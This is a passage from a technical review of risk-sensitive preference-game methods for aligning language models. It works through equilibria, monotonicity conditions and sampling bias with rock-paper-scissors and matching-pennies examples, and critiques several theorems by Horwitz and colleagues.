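The subscript y'∼π' means that the uncertainty comes from the opponent's choice of response. The player's own draws are still averaged through the sum over y. Apart from the penalty, the payoff is therefore still linear in π, and the best reply has the same form as before, with the risk-adjusted win rate in place of the average. If both players use the same risk measure, an equilibrium policy that both can share satisfies

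log π*(y) = log π_ref(y) + R_{y'∼π*}[ P(y beats y') ] / β + constant.

If R is the ordinary average, the fixed point is that of Nash learning from human feedback. For any other R, the right side of the equation is generally nonlinear in the opponent's policy, so proofs that rely on linear win rates need new arguments.

A technical reason for averaging a player's own draws is that an equilibrium may not exist if players are averse to their own randomness, as Mazumdar and colleagues point out. With this aversion, a mixture can be worth less than each of the responses in it. For example, at α = 0.5, a certain payoff of 0.5 and a payoff of 1 with probability 0.75 and 0 otherwise both have a CVaR of 0.5, but a policy that chooses between them with equal probability has a CVaR of only 0.375. Players would then avoid mixing even in games whose only equilibria are mixtures. Mazumdar and colleagues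 prove that an equilibrium always exists if players are averse only to their opponents' randomness.

With this choice, a policy's good responses can offset its bad ones. Suppose a policy gives a response with a risk-adjusted win rate of 0.7 nine times out of ten and one with a rate of 0.1 the rest of the time. Before the penalty, its payoff is 0.64, the same as that of a policy whose responses all score 0.64. Horwitz and colleagues criticize earlier methods for failing to distinguish a policy that occasionally produces a catastrophic response from one that never does. Their game lowers the score of a response that does very badly against some alternatives, but it still averages that score with those of the policy's better responses.

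### Rock, paper, scissors and a safe option

We can extend rock-paper-scissors with a fourth response that ties with everything. Without penalties, any policy that gives rock, paper and scissors equal probability is then an equilibrium policy, however often it gives the fourth response. The KL penalty selects the one closest to the reference policy, so if the reference policy gives each response a probability of 1/4, the penalty selects the reference policy itself.

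Risk aversion favors the fourth response, because it wins with probability 1/2 whatever the opponent does. Rock also has an average win rate of 1/2 against an opponent who gives rock, paper and scissors equally often, but it sometimes meets paper and loses for certain. Suppose the equilibrium policy gives rock, paper and scissors a probability of s each and the fourth response a probability of t. Under entropic risk, the fixed point becomes

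t/s = [ 1 + 2s( cosh(τ/2) − 1 ) ]^(1/(βτ)), with t = 1 − 3s,

where cosh(z) is the average of exp(z) and exp(−z). For β = 0.1 and τ = 10, the exponent is 1 and the equation becomes t/s ≈ 1 + 146.4s. Its solution is s ≈ 0.07 and t ≈ 0.79. The risk-adjusted win rate of rock is then 0.26, compared with 0.5 for the fourth response.

The following equilibria all use β = 0.1 and treat rock, paper and scissors alike.

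| Risk measure | Rock, paper and scissors, each | Fourth response |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 25% | 25% |
| Entropic, τ = 1 | 21% | 36% |
| Entropic, τ = 10 | 7% | 79% |
| CVaR, α = 0.25 | 10% | 70% |

Each player's risk depends on how the other plays. Against a fixed opponent that gives all four responses equally often, the best reply with τ = 10 gives the fourth response 93 percent of the time. If the opponent also shifts toward the fourth response, rock meets paper less often and becomes less risky, so the equilibrium share of the fourth response is lower, at 79 percent.

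Safety does not lower the worst-case average win rate in this example, because each of these policies wins at least half the time on average against any opponent. That rate falls if the safe response is slightly worse. Suppose the fourth response beats rock, paper and scissors with probability only 0.45 each. With β = 0.1, the equilibrium policy of the original game produces this response 17 percent of the time. With τ = 10, the risk-sensitive equilibrium policy produces it 77 percent of the time. An opponent who always plays rock wins 51 percent of comparisons against the first policy and 54 percent against the second.

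### Four places where risk can enter

The payoff above applies risk only to the opponent's responses. Horwitz and colleagues build a more general training loss with four places for it. Like the EGPO loss, it averages the squared difference between two responses' residuals over sampled pairs and prompts, but the residuals are now

e(y) = log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) − R_{y'∼π'}[ P(y beats y') ] / β.

Any of the averages in this calculation can be replaced with a risk measure.

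| Source of variation | What gets more weight | Changes the equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | prompts with a high training loss | no |
| Sampled pairs of responses | pairs with a high training loss | no |
| Annotators or groups | people who like the response least | yes |
| The opponent's responses | responses that are hardest to beat | yes |

The first two leave the equilibrium unchanged because they act outside the squared difference. At the equilibrium, all responses to a prompt have the same residual, so the loss is zero for every pair and prompt, however they are weighted. The other two act inside the residual and change the win rate that the policy is trained to match.

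Risk over prompts can still matter in practice, because a language model uses the same parameters for all prompts and may be unable to reach the equilibrium on every one. The extra weight then determines which prompts it fits best. But a high training loss on a prompt means that the policy is far from the equilibrium for that prompt. The loss doesn't measure whether the answers are harmful or how often they lose, and it is zero at the equilibrium even if all the available answers are bad.

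Risk over annotators or groups requires a preference model P(y beats y' | w) that depends on the person or group w. The risk-adjusted win rate of a response is then

R_w[ R_{y'∼π'}[ P(y beats y' | w) ] ].

This formula first adjusts for the opponent's responses within each group and then for differences between groups. The order can matter. Suppose two groups are equally large and the opponent gives C or D with equal probability. The first group always prefers y to C and D to y, while the second has the opposite preferences. Averaging over the opponent's responses first gives a win rate of 1/2 in both groups, leaving no risk across groups. Taking entropic risk across the groups first, with τ = 10, gives 0.07 against either response.

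This example contradicts the claim by Horwitz and colleagues that the order makes no difference if one of the two measures is an ordinary average. The order does not matter if both measures are entropic with the same τ, because both orders then reduce to a single average of exp(−τP) over all combinations of groups and responses.

### Do hard opponents stand in for vulnerable users?

Horwitz and colleagues focus on risk over the opponent's responses, but much of their motivation concerns differences between people. They object that averaging makes a response that some people love and others hate look the same as one that everybody finds acceptable. Accounting for risk over the opponent's responses does not generally fix this, because P(y beats y') is already an average over annotators.

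The table compares three responses whose win rates are the same against every opposing response. Both risk-adjusted columns use entropic risk with τ = 10.

| Response | Average | Risk over opponents | Risk over people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone prefers it with probability 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 60% always prefer it, 40% never do | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.09 |
| 1% never prefer it, the rest do with probability 0.6 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.44 |

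Accounting for risk over people distinguishes all three, but accounting for risk over opponents has no effect on any of them because their win rates do not vary with the opposing response.

Hard opponents can still reveal some harms. Suppose a reckless answer beats most alternatives with probability 0.7 but always loses to a careful answer, which the opponent gives 10 percent of the time. Its average win rate is 0.63, but its entropic risk with τ = 10 is 0.23. This works only if the opponent produces the careful answer often enough and the judge recognizes that it is better. If the harm affects only a small group and most annotators don't notice it, the reckless answer may not lose at all.

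Another limitation, for both kinds of risk, is that preference probabilities do not measure how bad a response is. Someone who slightly prefers the alternative and someone whom the response would endanger may both choose the alternative every time. Risk aversion gives these losses more weight but does not distinguish between them.

Applying risk across groups of people is closer to the stated goal, but someone has to choose the groups, and the judge has to predict each group's preferences separately. Horwitz and colleagues acknowledge that developers must decide which bad outcomes matter and how much, and they leave the choice of risk measure open. Their main method applies risk across opponents, but their experiments include variants that apply it across levels of harm severity.

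### Risk without a second player

A policy can also be trained to avoid risk without a game. Horwitz and colleagues describe one such method, a version of DPO that keeps the opponent fixed at the reference policy, π_ref. With entropic risk, each response has the same fixed reward as it would for a Stackelberg leader whose follower has π_ref as its reference policy. The method doesn't require solving a fixed-point equation, but it measures risk only against responses from the reference policy. In the four-response example with τ = 10, it therefore gives the safe option 93 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent at the equilibrium.

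Other single-player methods address different sources of risk. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, want a model to keep its safety training when someone later fine-tunes it for another task. They maximize the lowest average reward among all policies within a certain KL divergence of the trained policy. Solving for the worst such policy turns the objective into

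(average over prompts of −λ log E_{y∼π}[ exp(−r(y)/λ) ]) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The first term is entropic risk with τ = 1/λ, applied to the policy's own responses, so it penalizes occasional catastrophic responses that the risk-sensitive game averages with the rest. Suppose a policy gets a reward of 1 nine times out of ten and 0 otherwise. Its average reward is 0.9, but with λ = 0.1 its risk-adjusted value is 0.23. A policy that always gets 0.9 has a risk-adjusted value of 0.9. Although the objective penalizes the policy's own randomness, an optimal policy exists because there is no second player whose choices must also be in equilibrium.

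To check whether the KL limit is realistic, Sabbaghi and colleagues gave safety training to five models with up to 32 billion parameters, then fine-tuned them on grade-school math with a range of settings. Most runs stayed within a divergence of 0.3 per token. Safety and helpfulness both fell as the divergence grew, and helpfulness had nearly collapsed at about 0.3. In another test, they trained models on math with either the robust objective or GRPO, then fine-tuned them to write code. Afterward, the models trained with the robust objective were 22 percent more accurate on the MATH benchmark. These results support penalizing a policy's own bad responses, but they don't test whether the policy performs well against different opponents.

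Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure*, focus on the risk that a model drifts too far from its reference policy while learning from preferences. They treat a response as a sequence of decisions, one for each token, and apply a risk measure at every step instead of once to the whole response. At each position, they compare the two policies' probabilities for every possible next token z through

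log( π_ref(z) / π(z) ).

Averaging this quantity over tokens from the reference policy would give a KL divergence. The method replaces that average with a risk measure such as CVaR, sums the results over each response, and uses the difference between the preferred and rejected responses' totals to adjust the DPO loss. The reported experiments, on small, older models including GPT-2 Large, showed less drift and better alignment performance.

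The loss still assumes Bradley-Terry preferences, so it cannot represent cyclic preferences, and it has no opponent. "Risk" refers to three different things in these methods: strong opposing responses for Horwitz and colleagues, a policy's own low-reward responses for Sabbaghi and colleagues, and drift from the reference policy for Zhang, Li and colleagues. Evidence that a method reduces one of these risks is only weak evidence that it reduces the others.

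### Risk-averse quantal response equilibria

The idea of risk-averse players in games predates its use for language models. In *Model and Reinforcement Learning for Markov Games with Risk Preferences*, Huang, Pham and Haskell (2019) studied players who dislike uncertainty about both their environment and the other players' strategies. A Markov game has several steps, and the actions at each step affect the next situation.

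Horwitz and colleagues build most directly on Mazumdar and colleagues, who introduced the risk-averse quantal response equilibrium. Its players are risk-averse and choose imperfectly, and a penalty such as negative entropy represents their imperfect choices. Negative entropy works like a KL penalty with a uniform reference policy, but Horwitz and colleagues use a trained language model as the reference.

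Mazumdar and colleagues add risk aversion for a different reason, to make equilibria easier to compute. Finding a Nash equilibrium is computationally intractable in general, even in two-player games where every payoff is known. They prove that finding an equilibrium becomes tractable if the players are sufficiently risk-averse and choose imperfectly enough. This condition does not depend on the game's payoffs, so it covers general-sum games with no special structure. The proof gives every player an adversary of the kind described above, which turns an n-player game into a 2n-player game. Low-regret learning in this larger game then leads to an equilibrium.

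They also found settings that meet the condition and reproduce people's average choices in 13 laboratory games to within 1 percent. This suggests that the tractable equilibria are flexible enough to describe real behavior. It is weaker evidence that the theory predicts behavior, because they fitted the settings to the same observations.

Their paper distinguishes two ways to apply risk to a player who mixes. In the preference game, the aggregate version would be

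R_{y'∼π'}[ Σ_y π(y) P(y beats y') ].

One version first averages over the player's own responses and then adjusts for the opponent's. Horwitz and colleagues use the other version, which adjusts the win rate of each response separately and then averages.

The two versions differ greatly in the four-response example. A policy that gives all four responses equally often wins half the time against each opposing response, so its aggregate payoff carries no risk, and it remains an equilibrium of the aggregate version at any level of risk aversion. In the separate version with τ = 10, the equilibrium policy gives the fourth response 79 percent of the time. Because R is concave, the separate version never gives a policy a higher value than the aggregate version does, although Mazumdar and colleagues call the separate version less conservative. The separate version is easier to justify for a user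 who receives a single response, because the other responses the policy might have given do not help that user.

Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, extend the aggregate version to Markov games with very many states. They treat the risk from other players, whose strategies change as they learn, separately from the risk in the environment, whose rules stay fixed. They also prove that small errors in the estimated payoffs change the equilibrium only slightly, whereas a Nash equilibrium without penalties can change abruptly. In their experiments on coordination tasks, risk-averse players did about as well with their training partners as players trained with Nash-based methods, and their behavior was much more robust with unfamiliar partners.

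*Convergent Q-Learning for Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Markov Games through Behavioral Economics* (2025) connects these equilibria to monotone games. Under suitable conditions on risk aversion and the penalty, the risk-averse game is monotone whatever the original payoffs are, so existing algorithms for monotone games can solve it. With a KL penalty, however, the preference game is already strictly monotone without risk aversion, because the win rates cancel. Adding risk aversion could therefore make it lose monotonicity.

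## What remains of the zero-sum structure under risk

In the penalized preference game, the two players' win rates add up to a constant. This gives the game a unique equilibrium, and most of its convergence proofs rely on it. Risk aversion makes payoffs nonlinear, so they should no longer add up to a constant. Horwitz and colleagues call this obstacle "illusory". They argue that risk preserves the constant-sum structure "at the risk-adjusted payoff operator", the function that takes an opponent's policy and returns a risk-adjusted win rate for each response. Their algebra is correct, but it shows only that the game is still symmetric, not that the payoffs still add up to a constant.

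### What the lemma proves

Their Lemma 1 compares how the two players value giving the same response a against the same policy μ. If Y is a response drawn from μ, the first player values its win rate at R[P(a beats Y)]. The second player's payoff is the negative of its opponent's win rate, and it values that payoff at R[−P(Y beats a)].

1. For every Y, P(a beats Y) = 1 − P(Y beats a).
2. Therefore R[P(a beats Y)] = R[1 − P(Y beats a)].
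3. Raising a payoff by 1 raises its risk-adjusted value by 1, so the right side equals 1 + R[−P(Y beats a)].

The two players therefore have the same payoff function, apart from a constant that does not affect how they play, so the game is symmetric. For the game to be constant-sum, the two players' payoffs must add up to the same number whatever policies they use. The lemma does not show this, and rock-paper-scissors is a counterexample. The table uses entropic risk with τ = 10 and no penalty.

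| Match | First player | Second player | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock against rock | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Rock against a uniform mix | 0.109 | 0.5 | 0.609 |
| Uniform mix against a uniform mix | 0.109 | 0.109 | 0.218 |

In the second match, the player who always gives rock ties, loses or wins with equal probability, and values this at −(1/10) log((exp(−5) + 1 + exp(−10))/3), or 0.109. The other player, who mixes, always faces rock, so the result of each of its three responses is certain. Players average over their own draws without risk adjustment, so this player gets 0.5.

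A policy's risk penalty is its average win rate minus its risk-adjusted win rate. The two players' payoffs add up to 1 minus the sum of their penalties. If each player's penalty depended only on the opponent's policy, the game would have the same equilibria as a constant-sum game. But a player's penalty also depends on its own policy. In the game with the fourth response, which ties with everything, switching from rock to that response leaves the sum of the payoffs at 1 against an opponent who always gives rock, but raises it from 0.609 to 1 against the uniform mix.

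Horwitz and colleagues acknowledge that the players' certainty equivalents, the sure amounts they value as much as their uncertain payoffs, may not add up to zero. Their example is a coin that pays one player 1 or 0 and the other the negative of that. For α up to 1/2, CVaR values these payoffs at 0 and −1, which add up to −1. But risk-averse players maximize their certainty equivalents, so these values determine whether the players' interests are opposed.

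Mazumdar and colleagues had already shown that risk aversion can give opponents a common interest. In their example, two players each choose between the same two options, and one player wins if the choices match, like the goalkeeper in the penalty kick. Suppose the kicker shoots left 30 percent of the time, and the goalkeeper goes from diving left 20 percent of the time to 40 percent. With τ = 10 and risk applied to each player's aggregate payoff, the goalkeeper's value rises from 0.32 to 0.49 and the kicker's from 0.32 to 0.35.

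The same can happen when risk applies to each response separately, as in the preference game. If the goalkeeper stops diving left, the goalkeeper's value rises from 0.10 to 0.12, and the kicker's rises from 0.06 to 0.30 because the goalkeeper has become predictable.

### What symmetry still provides

Because both players have the same payoff function, they have the same best reply to any opposing policy μ. With entropic risk or CVaR, this reply changes continuously with μ, so Brouwer's fixed-point theorem implies that at least one policy is the best reply to itself. A symmetric equilibrium therefore exists for every β above zero, and a developer needs to store only one policy to represent it.

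Self-play may not find an equilibrium even when one exists. The low-regret argument for self-play used two facts: every policy wins half the time against its copy, and win rates are linear in the opponent's policy. Under risk, the first fails because rock is worth 0.5 against its copy, while the uniform mix is worth only 0.109 against its own. Linearity fails because a policy is worth less against a mixture than it is on average against the mixture's individual responses.

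Suppose a learner plays the four-response game against a copy of itself, without a penalty. Both give rock in one round, paper in the next and scissors in the third, then repeat. The learner earns 0.5 per round, and no fixed response would have earned more, so it has no regret. Its average policy is the uniform mix of rock, paper and scissors. But against that mix, the fourth response is worth 0.5 and each of the others is worth 0.109, so the average policy is far from an equilibrium.

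In general-sum games, low regret leads only to a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which players may coordinate through a shared signal. Gonzales and colleagues point out that such an equilibrium gives an individual policy no meaningful guarantee unless everyone follows the signal. A deployed language model shares no such signal with its opponents.

### The 50 percent guarantee

In the earlier example, a cautious response beats rock, paper and scissors with probability 0.45 each. Suppose an equilibrium policy gives this response with probability w and divides the rest equally among the other three. Against this policy, the uniform mix of rock, paper and scissors wins with probability

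0.5 (1 − w) + 0.55w = 0.5 + 0.05w.

The equilibrium policy therefore wins less than half the time whenever w is positive. Weakening the penalty brings its win rate closer to half in the original game, because w approaches zero as β does, but lowers it further when τ = 10 and the reference policy is uniform. In the latter case, the cautious response's share rises from 77 percent at β = 0.1 to 90 percent at β = 0.05 and 99 percent without a penalty. Without a penalty, the uniform mix wins almost 55 percent of the time.

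A weaker guarantee does survive when risk aversion is mild. Without a penalty, no policy π can have a higher risk-adjusted win rate against an equilibrium policy π* than π* has against its own copy. The average win rate of π* against its copy is 1/2. Adding back the risk charges gives

P(π beats π*) ≤ 1/2 + (risk charge of π) − (risk charge of π*),

where both charges are measured against π*. Neither charge can be negative. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so a charge is at most τ/8 for entropic risk and 1 − α for CVaR. The equilibrium policy therefore wins at least 47.5 percent of the time on average if τ = 0.2, and at least 45 percent if α = 0.95. For τ = 10 or α = 0.25, the bound guarantees nothing.

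### When risk outweighs the penalty

Without risk aversion, the penalty alone makes the game strictly monotone. Under risk, the preferences also affect the condition. For two policies π₁ and π₂, write V(y; π) for the risk-adjusted win rate of y against π. The game is monotone under self-play if the following quantity is never negative:

β [ KL(π₁ ‖ π₂) + KL(π₂ ‖ π₁) ] − Σ_y ( π₁(y) − π₂(y) ) ( V(y; π₁) − V(y; π₂) ).

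The last sum is zero for ordinary averages. It is positive when responses become more attractive as the opponent uses them more, so that a small change in policy reinforces itself. It is negative when they become less attractive, which counteracts the change.

Horwitz and colleagues define λ as the largest ratio of this sum to the squared size of the policy change, over small changes from any policy. In their Theorem 2, the penalty exceeds the distortion by β − 2λ, a margin called the modulus. When the modulus is positive, each extragradient step shrinks the error to about 1 − η(β − 2λ) times its previous value. They distinguish three regimes.

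| Distortion | Modulus | Stated consequence |
|---|---|---|
| λ ≤ 0 | β or more | risk reinforces the penalty |
| 0 < λ ≤ β/2 | less than β | convergence is slower |
| λ > β/2 | negative | monotonicity can fail and training may cycle |

At λ = β/2 the modulus is zero, so convergence at a steady rate and uniqueness require λ to be strictly smaller.

The first regime is narrower than its definition suggests, because λ can't be negative. Suppose an opponent mixes only two responses, y and z, and y beats z with probability 1/2 + d. Against y, the responses y and z win with probabilities 1/2 and 1/2 − d. Against z, they win with probabilities 1/2 + d and 1/2. In both cases y's win rate is higher by d, so its risk-adjusted win rate is also higher by d, however the opponent mixes. The sum is then zero for any change between two such mixtures, so λ, which is the worst case over all policies, is at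 least zero. Risk therefore never raises the guaranteed modulus above β. It can still stabilize play near a particular equilibrium, as it does with the fourth response in rock-paper-scissors, which becomes less attractive as the opponent uses it more.

The same argument shows that risk over the opponent's responses can change the equilibrium only when at least three responses are available.

Horwitz and colleagues also estimate how much risk aversion the penalty can offset. For small τ, their formula for entropic risk gives the condition

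τ ≤ 2β / (spread)²,

where the spread is the largest gap between two responses' average win rates against the same policy. For CVaR, the condition is

α ≥ Δ² / (Δ² + β/2),

where Δ is the largest range of a single response's win rates against different responses. In rock-paper-scissors, the spread and Δ are both 1. With β = 0.1, the conditions become τ ≤ 0.2 and α ≥ 0.95, which allow very little risk aversion. The main experiments use τ = 10 and α = 0.25. At α = 0.25, the CVaR condition would require β ≥ 6 if Δ = 1, and β ≥ 0.54 even if no response's win rates varied by more than 0.3. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so training may well converge outside them, but the theorem does not explain why.

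### Three equilibria from two pairs

Theorem 1 in the same paper states that for every β above zero, the risk-sensitive game has a unique equilibrium in which both players use the same policy. The proof starts from "the unique Nash equilibrium" and uses Lemma 1 to show that swapping the players' policies also gives an equilibrium. The two policies must therefore be identical if the equilibrium is unique, but the proof assumes uniqueness without establishing it. An appendix on learning from limited data states that without strong monotonicity there may be "multiple zeros", meaning several equilibria.

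The following calculation, which is not in the paper, gives an example with three. Four responses are split into two pairs. Responses in the same pair tie. Preferences between the pairs follow matching pennies, so each response always beats one member of the opposite pair and always loses to the other member.

| Probability that row beats column | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
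| A2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| B1 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| B2 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The reference policy gives each response a probability of 1/4. If a policy gives the two members of each pair equal probability, with a total of a for pair A and 1 − a for pair B, every response wins half the time on average against it. The reference policy is therefore the equilibrium of the original game.

Now apply entropic risk, and let c = cosh(τ/2).

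1. A response from pair A ties with probability a. Otherwise it wins or loses with equal probability. Its risk-adjusted win rate is 1/2 − (1/τ) log( a + (1 − a)c ).
2. For a response from pair B, the roles are reversed, which gives 1/2 − (1/τ) log( (1 − a) + ac ).
3. In a symmetric equilibrium, the log-odds of pair A equal the difference between these values divided by β. With odds r = a/(1 − a), this means

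r = [ (1 + rc) / (r + c) ]^(1/(βτ)).

4. The even split, r = 1, is always a solution. Near it, increasing log r by a small amount increases the logarithm of the right side by tanh²(τ/4)/(βτ) times that amount.
5. If this factor is greater than 1, the right side at first rises faster than r. It can never exceed c^(1/(βτ)), so r eventually catches up. On a logarithmic scale, the right side curves downward for r > 1, so the two sides meet exactly once there. Exchanging the pairs gives a third solution, with r < 1.

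There are therefore three symmetric equilibria of this kind whenever

β < tanh²(τ/4) / τ.

For τ = 10, this threshold is about 0.097. The table shows the equilibria for β = 0.05. The last column subtracts only the player's own penalty.

| Equilibrium | Pair A | Pair B | Risk-adjusted win rate | After the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 50% | 50% | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Mostly A | 99.98% | 0.02% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
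| Mostly B | 0.02% | 99.98% | 0.50 | 0.46 |

Risk aversion has turned the preference game into a coordination problem, in which each player does better by matching the other. If the opponent mostly uses pair A, then choosing A gives a near-certain tie while choosing B is a gamble, so a cautious player also chooses A. If one player uses the A policy and the other the B policy, each has a risk-adjusted win rate of 0.07.

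Training can therefore end in different places depending on where it starts. The even split is an unstable equilibrium. If a policy starts with 51 percent on pair A, repeated best replies raise that share above 99.9 percent after eight rounds. If it starts with 49 percent, they move it to pair B. Both resulting policies still win half the time on average against every opponent, so the 50 percent guarantee holds here. But the preferences don't favor either pair, so chance differences in training would determine which answers users see.

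The monotonicity condition is also cautious in this example. At the even split, a shift toward one pair produces a distortion of 0.39, so λ is at least that large and Theorem 2 requires β to be above 0.78, but the two extra equilibria appear only when β falls below 0.097. The small-τ formula measures distortion by gaps between average win rates, and at the even split every average is 1/2, so the formula misses the instability there. That instability comes from how much each response's individual results vary, a term of the same order in τ that the formula omits.

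### Equilibria in which the players differ

Theorem 1 can also fail because the players use different policies. This happens in rock-paper-scissors with the fourth response that always ties, if τ = 10, β = 0.05 and the reference policy is uniform. In the symmetric equilibrium, both players give the fourth response 91 percent of the time. In another equilibrium, the first player gives it 99.8 percent of the time and the second 29 percent. The second player has little risk to avoid because its opponent nearly always ties, so it stays close to the reference policy. The first player faces rock, paper or scissors 71 percent of the time, so it gives the fourth response to avoid risk.

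Self-play with small steps can still reach the symmetric equilibrium, because a single policy cannot differ from its own copy. But if two policies train separately, a small difference in how often they give the fourth response tends to grow. The symmetric version of the monotonicity condition does not detect this because it covers only cases where both players use the same policy. It can rule out a second symmetric equilibrium but not an asymmetric one. The joint version, Theorem 8, covers arbitrary pairs of policies and rules out both.

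Under entropic risk, another sufficient condition for a unique equilibrium is βτ > 1, whatever the preferences. Suppose the opponent changes its policy so that the log-odds between any two responses change by at most δ. The averages of exp(−τP) for two responses then change by factors whose ratio is at most exp(δ), so the difference between the responses' risk-adjusted win rates changes by at most δ/τ. The log-odds of the best reply therefore change by at most δ/(βτ), which is less than δ when βτ > 1. Repeated best replies then converge to the only equilibrium, in which both players use the same policy.

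For τ = 10, this condition guarantees a unique equilibrium when β is above 0.1. The two pairs have several equilibria when β is below 0.097, so the condition can't be improved much at this level of risk aversion.

More risk aversion can therefore make the game either harder or easier to solve. With β = 0.05, the two pairs have three symmetric equilibria when τ is between about 0.8 and 20, but only one when τ is lower or higher. At low τ, the game is stable because the win rates nearly cancel. At high τ, players focus on the worst possible result and hardly react to how likely it is. This helps explain why the monotonicity theorem requires risk aversion to be small, while *Convergent Q-Learning for Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Markov Games through Behavioral Economics* and Mazumdar and colleagues require it to be large enough in their results for arbitrary payoffs.

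### Players with different attitudes to risk

All the benefits of symmetry depend on both players using the same risk measure. Horwitz and colleagues suggest that a developer might want to train an optimistic player against a pessimistic one. The players then value the same situation differently, and a single policy can no longer play both sides.

The four-response game shows how much the policies can differ. The table uses β = 0.1, a uniform reference policy and policies that give rock, paper and scissors equal probability. The risk-averse player has τ = 10 and values an even chance of 1 or 0 at 0.07. The risk-seeking player has the opposite attitude to risk and values the same chance at 0.93.

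| First player | Second player | First player's share for the fourth response | Second player's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | Risk-neutral | 25% | 25% |
| Risk-averse | Risk-averse | 79% | 79% |
| Risk-averse | Risk-neutral | 93% | 25% |
| Risk-averse | Risk-seeking | 94% | 8% |

Self-play with the risk-averse measure would find the 79 percent policy, which is not the right reply to either of the other two opponents. A developer has to train two policies, each with its own payoff, and store a second model. The choice of opponent is also a design decision, because it affects how cautious the deployed policy will be.

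Theorem 8 covers this case and shows that extragradient and mirror descent on both policies converge to a unique equilibrium if the joint distortion is small enough, again with a modulus of β − 2λ. But for the second player, the theorem uses −R[P(y beats y')], while Lemma 1 uses R[−P(y beats y')]. Moving the minus sign outside turns a risk-averse player into a risk-seeking one, so if both players have the same R, the theorem's formula describes the last row of the table rather than the second. Modeling two risk-averse players requires the lemma's formula.

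The condition under which Mazumdar and colleagues prove that finding an equilibrium is tractable also covers players with different attitudes. For two players with penalty strengths ε₁ and ε₂, it is

ε₁ε₂ ≥ ξ₁ξ₂,

where ξ₁ and ξ₂ are inversely proportional to the players' levels of risk aversion. A very risk-averse player can therefore make up for one who is only slightly so. The condition does not guarantee a unique equilibrium. It applies to the aggregate version of risk, and they report that the separate version needs a somewhat stricter one. For entropic risk in the preference game, the argument about log-odds gives a similar rule: if both players have penalty strength β and their risk aversions are τ₁ and τ₂, the equilibrium is unique when β²τ₁τ₂ > 1.

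Without such a condition, players may also need to know more about each other. Huang and colleagues let every player in a Markov game have its own risk measure and prove that an equilibrium exists, but different equilibria can give a player different values. In their learning algorithm, each player must keep a model of the other players' costs and risk measures.

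## Training risk-sensitive policies and the evidence so far

The convergence conditions for risk-sensitive games assume that the algorithm knows each response's risk-adjusted win rate exactly. In practice, it estimates this rate from a few sampled opposing responses. The estimate is too high on average, so training produces a less cautious policy than the theory describes. Horwitz and colleagues propose a correction, derive a bound on how much data the game requires, and test risk-sensitive training on a small language model. The results suggest a gain on difficult prompts, but risk aversion was not the only difference between the methods they compared.

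### Why small samples hide risk

Suppose a response always beats half of the opponent's responses and always loses to the other half. With τ = 10, its entropic risk is 0.07. An algorithm that samples only two of the opponent's responses gets one of three estimates of this risk.

- With probability 1/4, the response beats both, and the estimate is 1.
- With probability 1/4, it loses to both, and the estimate is 0.
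- With probability 1/2, it wins once and loses once, and the estimate is 0.07.

The average estimate is 0.28, about four times the correct value. The error arises because entropic risk takes the logarithm of an average. The sample average of exp(−τX) is correct on average, but its negative logarithm is a convex function, so random errors raise the result more than they lower it. For m samples, the bias is roughly

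Var(Y) / (2τm E[Y]²), where Y = exp(−τX).

With a single sample, entropic risk and CVaR both equal the observed payoff. The average of that payoff is the ordinary win rate, so training with one sample is risk-neutral for any τ.

The table shows average estimates for τ = 10. The reckless answer from the earlier example wins with probability 0.7 against most responses but always loses to a careful answer that the opponent gives 10 percent of the time. The last column is for rock-paper-scissors again, with a fourth response that always ties. It shows how often the equilibrium policy gives this response if β = 0.1 and the average estimate replaces the exact risk-adjusted win rate.

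| Opposing responses sampled | Even chance of 1 or 0 | Reckless answer | Equilibrium share of the fourth response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 25% |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.58 | 49% |
| 8 | 0.08 | 0.40 | 68% |
| Exact value | 0.07 | 0.23 | 79% |

Eight samples are almost enough to estimate the value of the even chance, but not of the reckless answer. The careful answer is missing from 43 percent of batches of eight, and in those batches the reckless answer appears to be worth 0.7. The rare but serious losses that risk aversion is meant to prevent are therefore the hardest to estimate.

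More training steps do not remove this error. Random noise changes direction from step to step, so it largely averages out when the steps are small. Bias pushes every step in the same direction. In the analysis by Horwitz and colleagues, the squared error of extragradient after T steps has three parts:

- the initial error, which shrinks by a factor of 1 − ημ per step, where μ is the modulus β − 2λ
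- a bias term proportional to 1/(mμ)
- a noise term roughly proportional to η/(mμ)

More steps reduce the first part, and smaller steps reduce the third. Only more samples per step reduce the second.

Their general bound on the bias of entropic risk is far too loose when risk aversion is strong. For τ = 10, it allows an error of about 6 million divided by m, although the true value and the estimate both lie between 0 and 1.

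### Tracking the bias and subtracting it

The proposed correction is an algorithm called two-timescale extragradient (TT-EG), which keeps a running estimate of the bias for each response. Each round works as follows.

1. Sample m opposing responses from the current policy and estimate the risk-adjusted win rates. Subtract the tracked bias and take a look-ahead step.
2. Sample m responses from the look-ahead policy and estimate the win rates again. Subtract the tracked bias and take the actual step from the original policy.
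3. Estimate the bias from the second batch with the formula above, and update the tracker: new value = (1 − γ) × old value + γ × latest estimate.

The tracking rate γ is much larger than the policy's step size η, so the tracker adapts faster than the policy changes and its estimate stays up to date. The tracker also averages over many batches, which reduces noise, and it needs no additional samples. Horwitz and colleagues describe this as a Stackelberg game in which the policy leads and the tracker follows. Unlike the earlier follower, the tracker only estimates an error.

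With suitable constant step sizes, the remaining error shrinks as 1/m^(3/2) instead of 1/m. If the step sizes decrease in the right way, it shrinks as 1/m² for entropic risk.

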